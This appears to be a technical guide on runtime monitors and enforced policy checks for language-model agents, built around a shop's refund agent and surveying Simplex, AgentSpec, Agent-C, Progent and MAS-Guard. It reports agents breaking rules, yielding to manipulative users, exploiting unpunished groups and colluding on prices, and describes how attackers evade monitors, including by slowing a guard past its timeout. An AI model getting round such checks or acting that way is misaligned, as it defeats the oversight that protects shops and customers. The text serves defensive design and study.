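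For many refunds, the shop can use a more independent check that involves no language model. If the payment service compares the receiving account with the card Ann originally used, the text in the courier's report can't influence the result.

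## Building a runtime assurance monitor

An interlock can hold one large refund until staff approve it, but the shop can still exceed its $10,000 daily limit through many small refunds that the rules permit individually. A runtime assurance monitor tracks how close the whole system is to such a limit and switches control to a backup before the system exceeds it. Control engineers developed this method for physical systems such as aircraft, along with a precise rule for when to switch.

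### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, called Simplex, has three parts. An unverified high-performance controller runs the system most of the time. A simpler, verified backup controller performs less well but keeps the system safe. A verified decision module repeatedly checks the system's state and chooses which controller is in charge. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the module switches to the backup when the system could leave its safe region before the next update.

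The safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verification therefore gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. This suits language models, which nobody can verify and which providers often replace.

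The argument depends on the other two parts, the backup and the decision module. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one voids the guarantee. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex to protect against malware in the main controller and describes a version that runs the backup and decision module on a separate processor. The shop should likewise run its monitor outside the workers' environment.

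### When the monitor has to switch

A state can satisfy a rule and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its limits from that state onward.

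Let R be the set of recoverable states, T the time between checks, and δ the delay before the backup takes effect. The monitor may leave the main controller in charge only if

Reach(x, T + δ) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, and Reach(x, T + δ) contains every state the system could pass through in the next T + δ seconds, whatever the main controller does. After letting the main controller continue, the monitor cannot switch to the backup for T seconds, and the backup then needs another δ seconds to take effect. The check covers both periods, so the system is still in a recoverable state when the backup takes effect. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so a system that passes its first check stays safe.

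Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The distance it needs has three parts:

- Braking to a stop takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.
- The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes respond.
- It covers another 20 × 0.1 = 2 m before the next check.

The monitor must therefore switch at the first check that finds the obstacle less than 52 m away. At 51 m, waiting for one more check would leave 49 m, and the car needs 50 m.

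This calculation assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes respond. If the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during those 0.6 seconds, the threshold would rise from 52 m to about 60 m. If instead a wet road halved the braking force, it would rise to 92 m. The monitor needs a threshold calculated for the worst conditions it is meant to handle, because its guarantee doesn't cover anything worse.

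For a simple system like this, engineers can calculate R in advance. For a complex one, the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state and check that the path stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, such as at rest. Hobbs and colleagues explain that simulation handles changing surroundings better but is less accurate over long periods. The switching test in their worked example needs to be reversed before use, because as printed it activates the backup when the system is well inside the safe region.

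### Correcting an action instead of switching

A switch from normal driving to full braking is abrupt. The alternative is to change each action only as much as safety requires, using a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The monitor accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the action would change the margin, and α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but no faster than in proportion to what is left. When half the margin remains, it may shrink only half as fast, and at zero it may not shrink at all. From the actions that satisfy the inequality, the monitor picks the one closest to what the main controller requested.

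For the car, the margin is its distance from the obstacle minus the braking distance. With α at 0.5 per second and no delay in the brakes, the limits at 20 m/s are:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin | What the monitor permits |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 50 m | Acceleration of up to 1.25 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Constant speed at most |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

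The car starts to slow at 80 m, much earlier than with a switch, but it slows gently. A larger α would make the car brake later and harder. The method also needs more computing power and a mathematical model of how each action changes the margin.

Small corrections make less sense for tool calls. A car can brake slightly harder, but paying Ann $310 instead of $620 leaves her short without making the refund safer. A monitor for agents can instead reject the call and have the model propose another.

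Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, has a similar technique called shielding. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a shield as a component that corrects wrong outputs from unverified parts of a system while the system runs. A shield can also remove unsafe actions before the program chooses one. Either kind lets the program explore during training without causing harm. But if a shield replaces unsafe actions without penalizing the program, the program has no reason to stop proposing them and may be dangerous without the shield.

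### The record in aviation

Commercial aircraft must average fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Test flights alone cannot show that a complex controller meets this limit. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, instead describes how to bound such a controller with a monitor and recovery functions that engineers can verify.

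The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on F-16 fighters since 2014, applies the same idea to human pilots. The aircraft's computer continuously projects the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, and compares it with a terrain map. When the projected path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

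In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor called on him three times to recover, and at about the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give Auto GCAS's reliability as 98 per cent, which is valuable in a last defence behind a trained pilot but would be too low if the monitor were the only safeguard.

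The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. To avoid this, the designers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they made the system take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

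Auto GCAS also stays inactive if a subsystem it needs has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This normally leaves a trained pilot in control. The shop's payment service should instead refuse refunds when the monitor fails, because otherwise a language model would be free to spend money.

### The daily refund limit

Switching the shop to its backup, in which workers only draft refunds and staff issue them, prevents new automatic payments but cannot recall those already on their way. These unsettled refunds are like the distance the car travels before its brakes respond.

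Suppose the monitor can read only the total of settled refunds, and each of the eight workers can have one unsettled refund of up to $500. Before it approves a new refund, the monitor has to assume that the other seven workers each have $500 on the way. With S as the settled total, it may approve the refund only if

S + 8 × $500 ≤ $10,000

It must therefore stop approving refunds once the settled total passes $6,000. At $6,100, one more approval could take the day's total to $10,100.

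This margin leaves much of the budget unspent. If refunds average $180, eight of them come to $1,440, so the workers will typically stop with more than $2,500 left. The calculation fails if a worker can start a new refund before its previous one has settled. If the bank took two days to settle payments, the day's settled total would stay at zero and the monitor would never switch.

Reserving each amount before paying it removes the margin:

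1. A worker requests a refund of $400.
2. In one indivisible step, the payment service adds the settled and reserved amounts, checks that another $400 fits under $10,000, and reserves it.
3. The payment service sends the money.
4. If the payment succeeds, the service moves the $400 from the reserved total to the settled total. If it definitely fails, the service releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear, the $400 stays reserved until someone has checked.

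Suppose the total is $9,600 and all eight workers request $400 at once. The first reservation brings the total to exactly $10,000, and the service refuses the other seven requests.

The limit is now an interlock, and the monitor only has to keep the handover orderly. It can switch every worker to drafting once less than $500 remains, so that no worker promises a customer a payment that the service would refuse. Staff-approved refunds above $500 also need reservations if they count towards the same limit.

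Reservations work because the shop knows the size of a refund before paying it. The cost of a computing job may be unknown when an agent starts it, so the agent's monitor has to reserve the maximum cost for each job or keep a margin for the jobs already running.

### Choosing a backup

In read-only mode, the workers can still look up orders and answer questions but can't change anything. This mode is easy to enforce by withdrawing their write permissions, but it can leave tasks half done, as an emergency stop can.

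A queue for staff keeps refunds moving as long as staff can keep up. If the workers draft 60 refunds an hour and staff can issue 40, the queue grows by 20 an hour and reaches 960 after 48 hours. Staff need 24 hours to clear that many, so new requests start to miss the shop's 24-hour deadline for an answer.

The shop can't prove in advance that enough staff will be available. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) deals with backup controllers too complex to verify in advance, such as neural networks that keep groups of F-16s from colliding. It proves that checks made while the system runs can replace the advance proof. The shop could likewise have its monitor check the queue's length and the number of staff on duty, and slow the workers down while the queue still has room.

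Rollback restores an earlier version of the data or software. It suits agents that edit code or databases, if someone has tested the saved copy. But it deletes legitimate changes made since the copy was saved, and it cannot recall an email or a payment. If an agent relies on rollback, its state is recoverable only while every change so far can be undone, so the monitor must switch before the first irreversible action.

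Stopping can itself violate a rule. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules for self-driving cars on cases including one where the car stopped in the fast lane behind an obstacle instead of changing lanes. Similarly, Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling. An agent moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable if it stops halfway, so its backup controller should finish or reverse the move before stopping.

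The backup can also take effect in steps. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent that loses its full authority might get lower position limits, need human approval for each trade, or only make recommendations. The shop could lower the refund limit from $500 to $100 once the total reaches $8,000, before it switches to drafts.

The builder also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. A monitor that returns control as soon as the danger has passed may switch back and forth, for instance when a failed payment releases a reservation and brings the total just below the threshold. A latched monitor waits for a separate release condition. For the daily limit, this can be the start of a new day, but after a suspected attack, a named person should decide. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) requires human authorisation for every recovery, though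 the proposal is conceptual and nobody has built it.

A monitor can switch to the safe controller less often if the complex controller has better information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that passes limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. The shop could similarly tell its workers how much of the budget remains. This would not weaken its guarantee, because the payment service would still check every refund.

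### AgentSpec

Several research systems monitor language-model agents at runtime. In Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec, each rule has three main parts: a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. For example, one rule applies just before a money transfer and requires the agent to ask the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member.

A rule can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a predefined action, or having the language model examine its own plan and choose a correction. Only stopping the agent and running a predefined action give a fixed result. Asking the user depends on the user's attention, and self-examination relies on the same model that proposed the action.

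Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the categories, the rules flagged none of the 58 programs because the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs in the other categories. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

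In tests with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task but also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In eight driving scenarios, cars with the rules obeyed the traffic laws every time. Checking a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds in the code and robot tests, compared with an average of about 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole run.

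People had written those rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. The robot results are hard to interpret, because the paper reports that the rules stopped 95.6 per cent of risky cases but that their recall, normally the share of such cases caught, was 71.0 per cent.

One of the model's driving rules made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² with no delay, it can stop in that distance only when travelling below about 7 m/s. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m, so the rule would act long after the last recoverable state.

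### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call against the history of the run. A developer writes rules about the sequence of actions, such as "the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order". Rules can also refer to stored data. For example, one rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

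When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logic. A solver then checks whether the run can still satisfy the rules. If the solver can't confirm this, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there, but with commercial models it has to send a new prompt. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error instead of making the call.

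Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the run still complies after that call. They tested the system on simulated customer service tasks. For the 115 retail tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B gave these results:

| Guard | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a model that judges each call | 77.1% | 9.6% |
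| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The proof already implies 100 per cent compliance, so that result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The number of completed tasks is more informative, because a guard that blocked everything would also follow the rules. AgentSpec's score depends partly on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into its language. With this model, AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7 per cent against 35.8.

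Stronger models broke fewer rules but still benefited from Agent-C. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.0 per cent of the ordinary retail tasks. It also carried out the harmful request in five of 17 further retail tasks in which a simulated user tried to get it to break the rules. With Agent-C, it followed the rules in all of these tasks and completed slightly more of the ordinary ones. Newer models may need less correction, and Agent-C slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard.

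Agent-C's proof assumes that no other process changes the stored data while Agent-C checks a call. The shop's eight workers break this assumption because they all change the day's total, so the daily limit still needs reservations in the payment service.

The proof is also weaker for rules that require a later action, such as a ledger entry after each refund. Agent-C lets the refund through because the entry could still follow. If the worker finishes without writing it, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the money has already gone. The shop can avoid this by having the payment service write the entry itself.

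### Fixed checks and model judges

A fixed check returns the same result for the same facts. A model used as a judge can miss a violation, and an agent or attacker can try again. If a judge misses 1 per cent of forbidden calls, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 63 per cent.

| Monitor | What decides | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec with a stop response | A coded rule | Stops every action that the rule recognises as forbidden |
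| AgentSpec with self-examination | The agent's own model | A probability |
| Agent-C | A logic solver | Every call it returns complies with the written rules, if the stored data are accurate and nothing else changes them |
| DynaGuard | A separate model | A probability |

Even the guarantees in this table cover only calls that reach the monitor. AgentSpec's main version hooks into LangChain, a library for building agents, so it has the same weakness as any check inside the agent's own program.

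The 2026 systems also differ in what they guarantee. Agent Behavioral Contracts, which Kaptein and colleagues consider the most formally rigorous work in the area, offers a probabilistic guarantee that an agent will comply with its rules. This can help an organisation estimate how often an agent will break a rule, but any particular run may still contain a violation. *Kairos* guarantees that every effect waits for the monitor to release it, but it may let a language model make that decision.

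A shop can combine fixed checks and a model in a similar way. Fixed checks should enforce the daily limit and the receiving account. A model can look for warning signs that code can't define, such as a customer changing their story during the conversation, as long as its only power is to send more refunds to staff for review. Its mistakes can then delay a valid refund or leave a suspicious one subject only to the fixed checks, but they can't authorise a payment that those checks would refuse.

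## Stating the guarantee and measuring its cost

The shop now has enough fixed checks to write a guarantee about its refund agent. The guarantee must list the rules it covers and the assumptions it depends on, so that whoever decides whether the system is finished can examine each assumption separately.

### The refund agent's guarantee

If the five assumptions in the table below hold, the payment service never releases a refund that breaks one of these rules:

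1. The order belongs to the customer who logged in and is under 30 days old.
2. Refunds on one order total at most $500, unless staff have approved the exact refund.
3. All refunds released in a day total at most $10,000.
4. The money goes to the original card or to an account that the customer entered after logging in.

With A₁ to A₅ for the assumptions, this means that for every run r of the system,

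A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃ ∧ A₄ ∧ A₅ ⇒ r obeys all four rules

"Every run" includes those in which an attacker fully controls the model's output.

| Assumption | Evidence the shop can collect | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the check | A developer tries each known route from inside a worker's environment, and every attempt fails | A route missing from the list |
| The facts are genuine | The customer's identity comes from the login, and workers cannot write to the order database | A date that staff entered wrongly |
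| The policy says what was meant | A solver proves each limit, and Dana has judged test cases on both sides of it | A misreading of the handbook that nobody noticed |
| The engine is correct | Cedar has proofs and heavy random testing, and the shop has tested its own code | A fault in the shop's code, which has no proof |
| The agent cannot alter the guard | Attempts to change the policy, the totals and the log from a worker's account fail | A flaw in the operating system |

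This evidence varies in strength. Cedar's decision algorithm has a machine-checked proof, but Cedar does not keep the daily total, so rule 3 depends on code that the shop wrote and tested but did not prove correct. The third assumption is also hard to meet. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assesses a system called Progent and concludes that its guarantee depends heavily on people writing correct and complete policies, which they often fail to do.

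A false assumption can affect one rule or all of them. A wrong date in the database undermines only rule 1, while an unguarded route to the payment provider undermines all four.

### Who may change the policy

The guarantee covers one version of the policy, so the shop also has to control edits. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The system limits an agent's tool calls with allow and forbid rules, which a language model writes for each task and revises as the agent learns more. Because an attacker's text could influence a revision, a solver first compares it with the current policy. As with the shop's delegated tokens, the revision takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the current policy blocks. Any other revision needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds only one. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without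 approval, a property the paper calls monotonic confinement. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, 6 per cent of revisions needed approval.

The shop can use the same comparison when its staff edit the policy, requiring two people to loosen it but only one to tighten it. The solver checks whether a rewritten rule is looser than the old one, so nobody has to judge that themselves.

Other parts of Progent suit the shop less well. It writes the first policy from the user's request and assumes that the user is honest. Ann might be trying to cheat the shop, so the shop has to write the policy itself. Progent's general rules also override its rules for a single task, so a broad general permission cancels a narrower limit for the task. A builder who copies this should put only prohibitions in the general layer.

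### What the guarantee leaves out

An agent can cause harm using only permitted steps. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, such as tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options. In the shop, a customer can lie about a broken kettle and get a refund that obeys all four rules. Neither Progent nor the shop's guarantee covers harmful text, so a worker could tell Ann that a damaged kettle is safe to use.

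Several agents can also cause harm together even when each follows its own rules. Suppose the refund worker pays Ann for the kettle and a warehouse agent sends her a replacement. Each action is permitted, but together they compensate her twice.

Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover rules that nobody wrote. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a violation if an agent spends its whole budget without producing anything usable. The shop has no such rule, so a worker could spend $40 of computing time on one kettle, reach no decision, and still comply.

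### Five measures to report together

An agent that never pays a refund also keeps the guarantee. To find out what the controls cost, the shop should report five measures from the same set of runs:

| Measure | What the shop counts | What a good figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violation attempts | Forbidden refunds that workers request | Workers that request very little |
| Realized violations | Forbidden refunds that the shop pays | A guard that refuses everything |
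| False denials | Legitimate refunds that the guard refuses | A guard that allows everything |
| Completed tasks | Conversations that end with the right result | Results that a worker reached by breaking a rule |
| Delay | Extra time per request, both typical and worst | A few customers who wait for days |

Tripathi and colleagues report that their system intervened on 94.8 per cent of events that violated the policy, and that agents completed 86.9 per cent of tasks. Interventions include requests for human approval as well as refusals, so the first figure is not the share of violations that the system prevented.

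Completed tasks are easy to miscount. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for an email listing five departments. One guard blocked the internal message that contained the list, and the email that went out said the data were unavailable. A test that checked only whether the agent had sent an email would have counted this as a success.

A guard can also stop an attack and leave the user's work unfinished. In another of their examples, three guards each blocked a planted instruction to steal a researcher's identity, but the agent did not complete the original research task under any of them. Kachuee and colleagues measure completion only in runs without attacks, so their completion rates do not reflect such failures. The shop should measure completion both with and without attacks.

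It should also decide in advance how large a drop in task completion it will accept. Kachuee and colleagues accept a guard if the guarded agent's completion rate stays above the lower end of the unguarded agent's 95 per cent confidence interval. With GPT-5.6-Terra, completion fell from 50.0 to 48.4 per cent, just above the limit of 47.9. This standard is easier to meet in a smaller test, because the confidence interval is wider. In one set of 99 tasks the margin of error was 8.8 percentage points, so completion could have fallen by 8 points and the guard would still have passed.

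Delay can weaken a guarantee too. If MAS-Guard, the system the paper describes, takes longer than 45 seconds to check a message between agents, it cancels the checks and lets the message through. An attacker who can slow the checks past that limit can therefore avoid them. The shop's payment service already treats a missing answer as a refusal.

### What zero violations can establish

Suppose the shop runs n independent trials and finds no violations. If each trial has a probability p of a violation, the chance of this clean result is

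(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To bound the rate at 0.1 per cent, the shop therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no violations, or about 4,700 with one. If it handles 1,000 refund requests a day, even that bound is compatible with one forbidden refund a day.

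Kachuee and colleagues report that MAS-Guard stopped all 2,324 attacks in one benchmark, an attack success rate of 0.0 per cent with a margin of 0.2. The formula above gives 0.13 per cent. Their margin is wider because they used a different, two-sided interval.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real requests. If the shop runs the same 50 conversations 60 times each, its 3,000 runs cover only 50 situations. A fault that appears only when a customer has two accounts will never show up if none of the 50 customers has two.

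Trials of a fixed check mainly test the assumptions. The solver has already proved that Cedar denies an unapproved refund of $620, but a trial might reveal a way to bypass Cedar. When a person or a language model makes the decision, there is no such proof, so the measured rate is the main evidence.

### Attackers who know the defence

The 3/n bound assumes that the probability of a violation stays the same, but attackers search for inputs that work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of twelve defences, most with reported attack success near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The paper argues that newer defences, which check an agent's actions, have not faced the same test. Shi and colleagues, however, ran one adaptive attack to examine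 the effect of users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced attack success substantially.

Adaptive tests differ in how much they let the attacker do. *SIEVE* (2025) gave a language model the defence's scoring rules and a record of how the defence had handled each original attack. The model then rewrote each attack once. Attack success rose only from 5.94 to 7.5 per cent, though the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 43.8 to 38.4 per cent. A defence that withstands one rewrite may still fail against the attacker in *AttriGuard* (2026), who gets 200 attempts per case and feedback from each one, such as which calls the defence blocked.

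Persuasive text cannot change the result of a fixed comparison, so an attacker would do better to target the assumptions. They might look for an order field that customers can edit, or send Dana so many requests that she stops reading them. The shop's testers should therefore have the policy and the source code, and try to make each assumption false.

### Written instructions compared with enforced rules

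Hong and colleagues, whose count of enforceable rules appeared earlier, also tested the effect of enforcing those rules in software, using the same airline, in-car and medical agents. In every condition, the agent had the full policy in its instructions and another model played the user. In the runs without enforcement, the checks recorded violations but did not block them.

| Test | Tasks | Runs with a violation, no enforcement | Tasks completed, without and with enforcement |
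|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36%, 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59%, 67% |
| Medical, GPT-5, manipulative users | 50 | 62% | Not measured |

In another version of the medical test, the agent had two general tools for sending web requests instead of eight specific ones. Violations were more common, at 39 per cent with ordinary users and 78 per cent with manipulative ones. Across all the tests, agents that had the rules only in their instructions broke an enforceable rule in 20 to 78 per cent of runs.

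Some of these violations may have been harmless. When a check needed a fact that the original tool call did not contain, such as the customer's identity, the researchers paused the run and asked the model to make the call again with that fact. If the model couldn't supply it, they counted the run as unsafe.

With enforcement on, the software rejected every call that broke a covered rule, so the violation rate was zero by construction. The researchers did not measure it separately. The in-car benchmark's own score for following the whole policy, which relies partly on a model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

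Completion rose in every comparison, which is more surprising because guards are often expected to hinder agents. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car assistant and for the medical assistant with specific tools, but not for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks, so the test could detect only large effects. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from the error message that comes with a refusal. An agent that tries to cancel the wrong ticket learns which rule it broke and can try again, whereas without the check it would finish with the wrong result.

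### Why two sets of fixed checks gave opposite results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten agent scenarios. Attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, while the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The tests were conservative because they simulated a careless user who approved every new permission. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. On ASB, most of the remaining successful attacks used malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped these attacks too.

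MAS-Guard combines fixed checks with language models that look for attacks. On 6,615 attack cases from six benchmarks, the full system reduced attack success from 27.1 to 4.8 per cent with GPT-5.6-Terra. The fixed checks alone reduced it only to 26.4 per cent. The 27.1 and 26.4 per cent figures each have a margin of error of 1.1 points.

Little of that small fall came from the checks. The published rates imply about 43 fewer successful attacks, about 26 of them in OverThink, a benchmark whose attacks hide a puzzle in a document so that the model wastes effort on it. OverThink supplied 2,324 of the attack cases, but Kachuee and colleagues wrote no fixed rules for it, so the change there was probably due to chance.

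The two systems' fixed checks examined different things:

| System | What the fixed checks examined | Attack success on ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Whether the task needed this tool with these arguments | From 70.3% to 3.9% |
| MAS-Guard, fixed checks only | Whether the message took a permitted route in a permitted format | From 44.6% to 44.7% |

The models and test cases differed, so only the change within each row is informative. An ASB attack succeeds when the agent calls a malicious tool, and MAS-Guard's rules had to permit calls from agent to tool for ordinary work. MAS-Guard can also check an agent's declared capabilities, but the researchers switched this off for ASB because ASB's tool names didn't correspond to stable capabilities. Progent's list for each task usually left out the malicious tool.

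MAS-Guard gives an education example of the same gap. An attacker turned a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The request passed the format and capability checks because the agent was allowed to read student records, so a language model had to catch it. A permission that named the student, as the shop's token names order 4471, would also have blocked the request.

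The shop's checks compare the order, amount and receiving account with stored facts, so they are closer to the checks in Progent and in the work of Hong and colleagues. The shop may still need a language model for harms that its four rules do not cover, such as a reply that reveals private information. In MAS-Guard's tests on leaks of private data, a model that checked messages against each agent's role reduced attack success from 23.1 to 5.7 per cent by itself, while the fixed checks reduced it only to 22.8 per cent.

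## What institutional designs add, and the experiments so far

The shop's four rules make certain refunds impossible, whatever a worker or an attacker tries. Institutional designs for agents more often leave a forbidden act possible and penalise whoever commits it.

### Making an act impossible or punishing it

Research on normative multi-agent systems, in which many programs act under shared rules, distinguishes two ways to enforce those rules, regimentation and sanctioning. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) explains that regimentation makes bad behaviour impossible but reduces the agents' autonomy, while sanctioning only discourages it. For example, a station barrier that opens only for a valid ticket is regimentation, while an inspector who fines passengers without tickets is sanctioning.

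Sanctions still need enforcement that the offender cannot refuse. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a guard who throws a passenger off the train for refusing to pay a fine. Similarly, a fine on an agent works only if software deducts it, and a suspension only if software rejects the agent's calls.

According to the same work, regimentation is possible only if someone can build the constraint, and it also blocks justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. The shop's 30-day limit blocks even a justified refund, such as one to a customer who spent the month in hospital. Under a rule backed by sanctions, staff could refund her and justify the payment afterwards.

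### The case for institutions

Collusion is the hardest problem for a fixed check, because the rules can permit every action involved. Suppose the shop and a competitor each use an agent to set prices, and both agents learn to keep kettles at $60 instead of undercutting each other. Each price is within the limits its owner set, but the pattern of prices across both companies over many days is harmful.

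The stored facts also can't settle some disputes, such as whether Ann's kettle arrived broken. Someone has to hear her evidence and have the power to change the result. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, argue that any system of agents with social consequences already allocates duties, burdens of proof and chances to contest a decision. A builder who doesn't choose this allocation still creates one by default, usually one that gives the customer no appeal.

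Policy-as-code enforces the current rules, but rules have to change, and it does not determine who may change them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents in a simulated fishery write their own rules. The agents choose their catches, discuss possible rules, write them as short programs and vote. They can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group.

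The argument is strongest when the agents have different owners. Ruan and Zhang (2026) point out in *AgentCity* that common agent frameworks assume one organisation owns every agent, writes the rules and can inspect everything. The shop can refuse a request from Ann's shopping assistant, but it can't rewrite the assistant's instructions or read its logs. If assistants from many companies trade with many shops, no single company can impose rules on them all. They need shared rules and consequences for each agent's owner.

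### The case for the four controls

A fixed check acts before the harm, while a sanction usually comes after the money has gone.

Sanctions also depend on incentives. A fine changes an agent's behavior only if the agent's objective includes the money, and the refund worker has no money of its own. The shop could fine the worker's developer instead, but the developer then has to find and correct the fault. Agents may also avoid sanctions. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free riders and one that did not. Agents based on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models tuned for reasoning joined the group without it and exploited that group.

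Fixed checks also run in milliseconds and need fewer parts. An institution needs monitors, records, judges and a way to correct wrongful penalties, and each of these can fail or be attacked. If a refund above $500 lacks approval, the shop gains nothing by allowing the payment and reviewing it afterwards.

### How a governance graph works

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions for collusion in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products. The models could not message each other, but both received a record of past quantities, prices and profits.

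Two firms might collude by dividing products between them. Suppose each product's price is $100 minus the number of units sold. Firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If they compete, both firms make both products, the price of each is about $63, and each firm earns about $722 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make for $40, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900, though neither firm's decision to drop a product looks forbidden on its own.

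A governance graph is a public file that lists the statuses a firm can have, the permitted moves between them and the consequences. The experiment used five statuses:

| Status | When it applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | At the start and after recovery | None |
| Warning | The firms show signs of dividing the market | A public notice |
| Fined | The signs continue | A fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a $200 minimum |
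| Suspended | Coordination persists | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Credited | A fined firm uses credits earned in clean rounds | A smaller penalty and a route back to Active |

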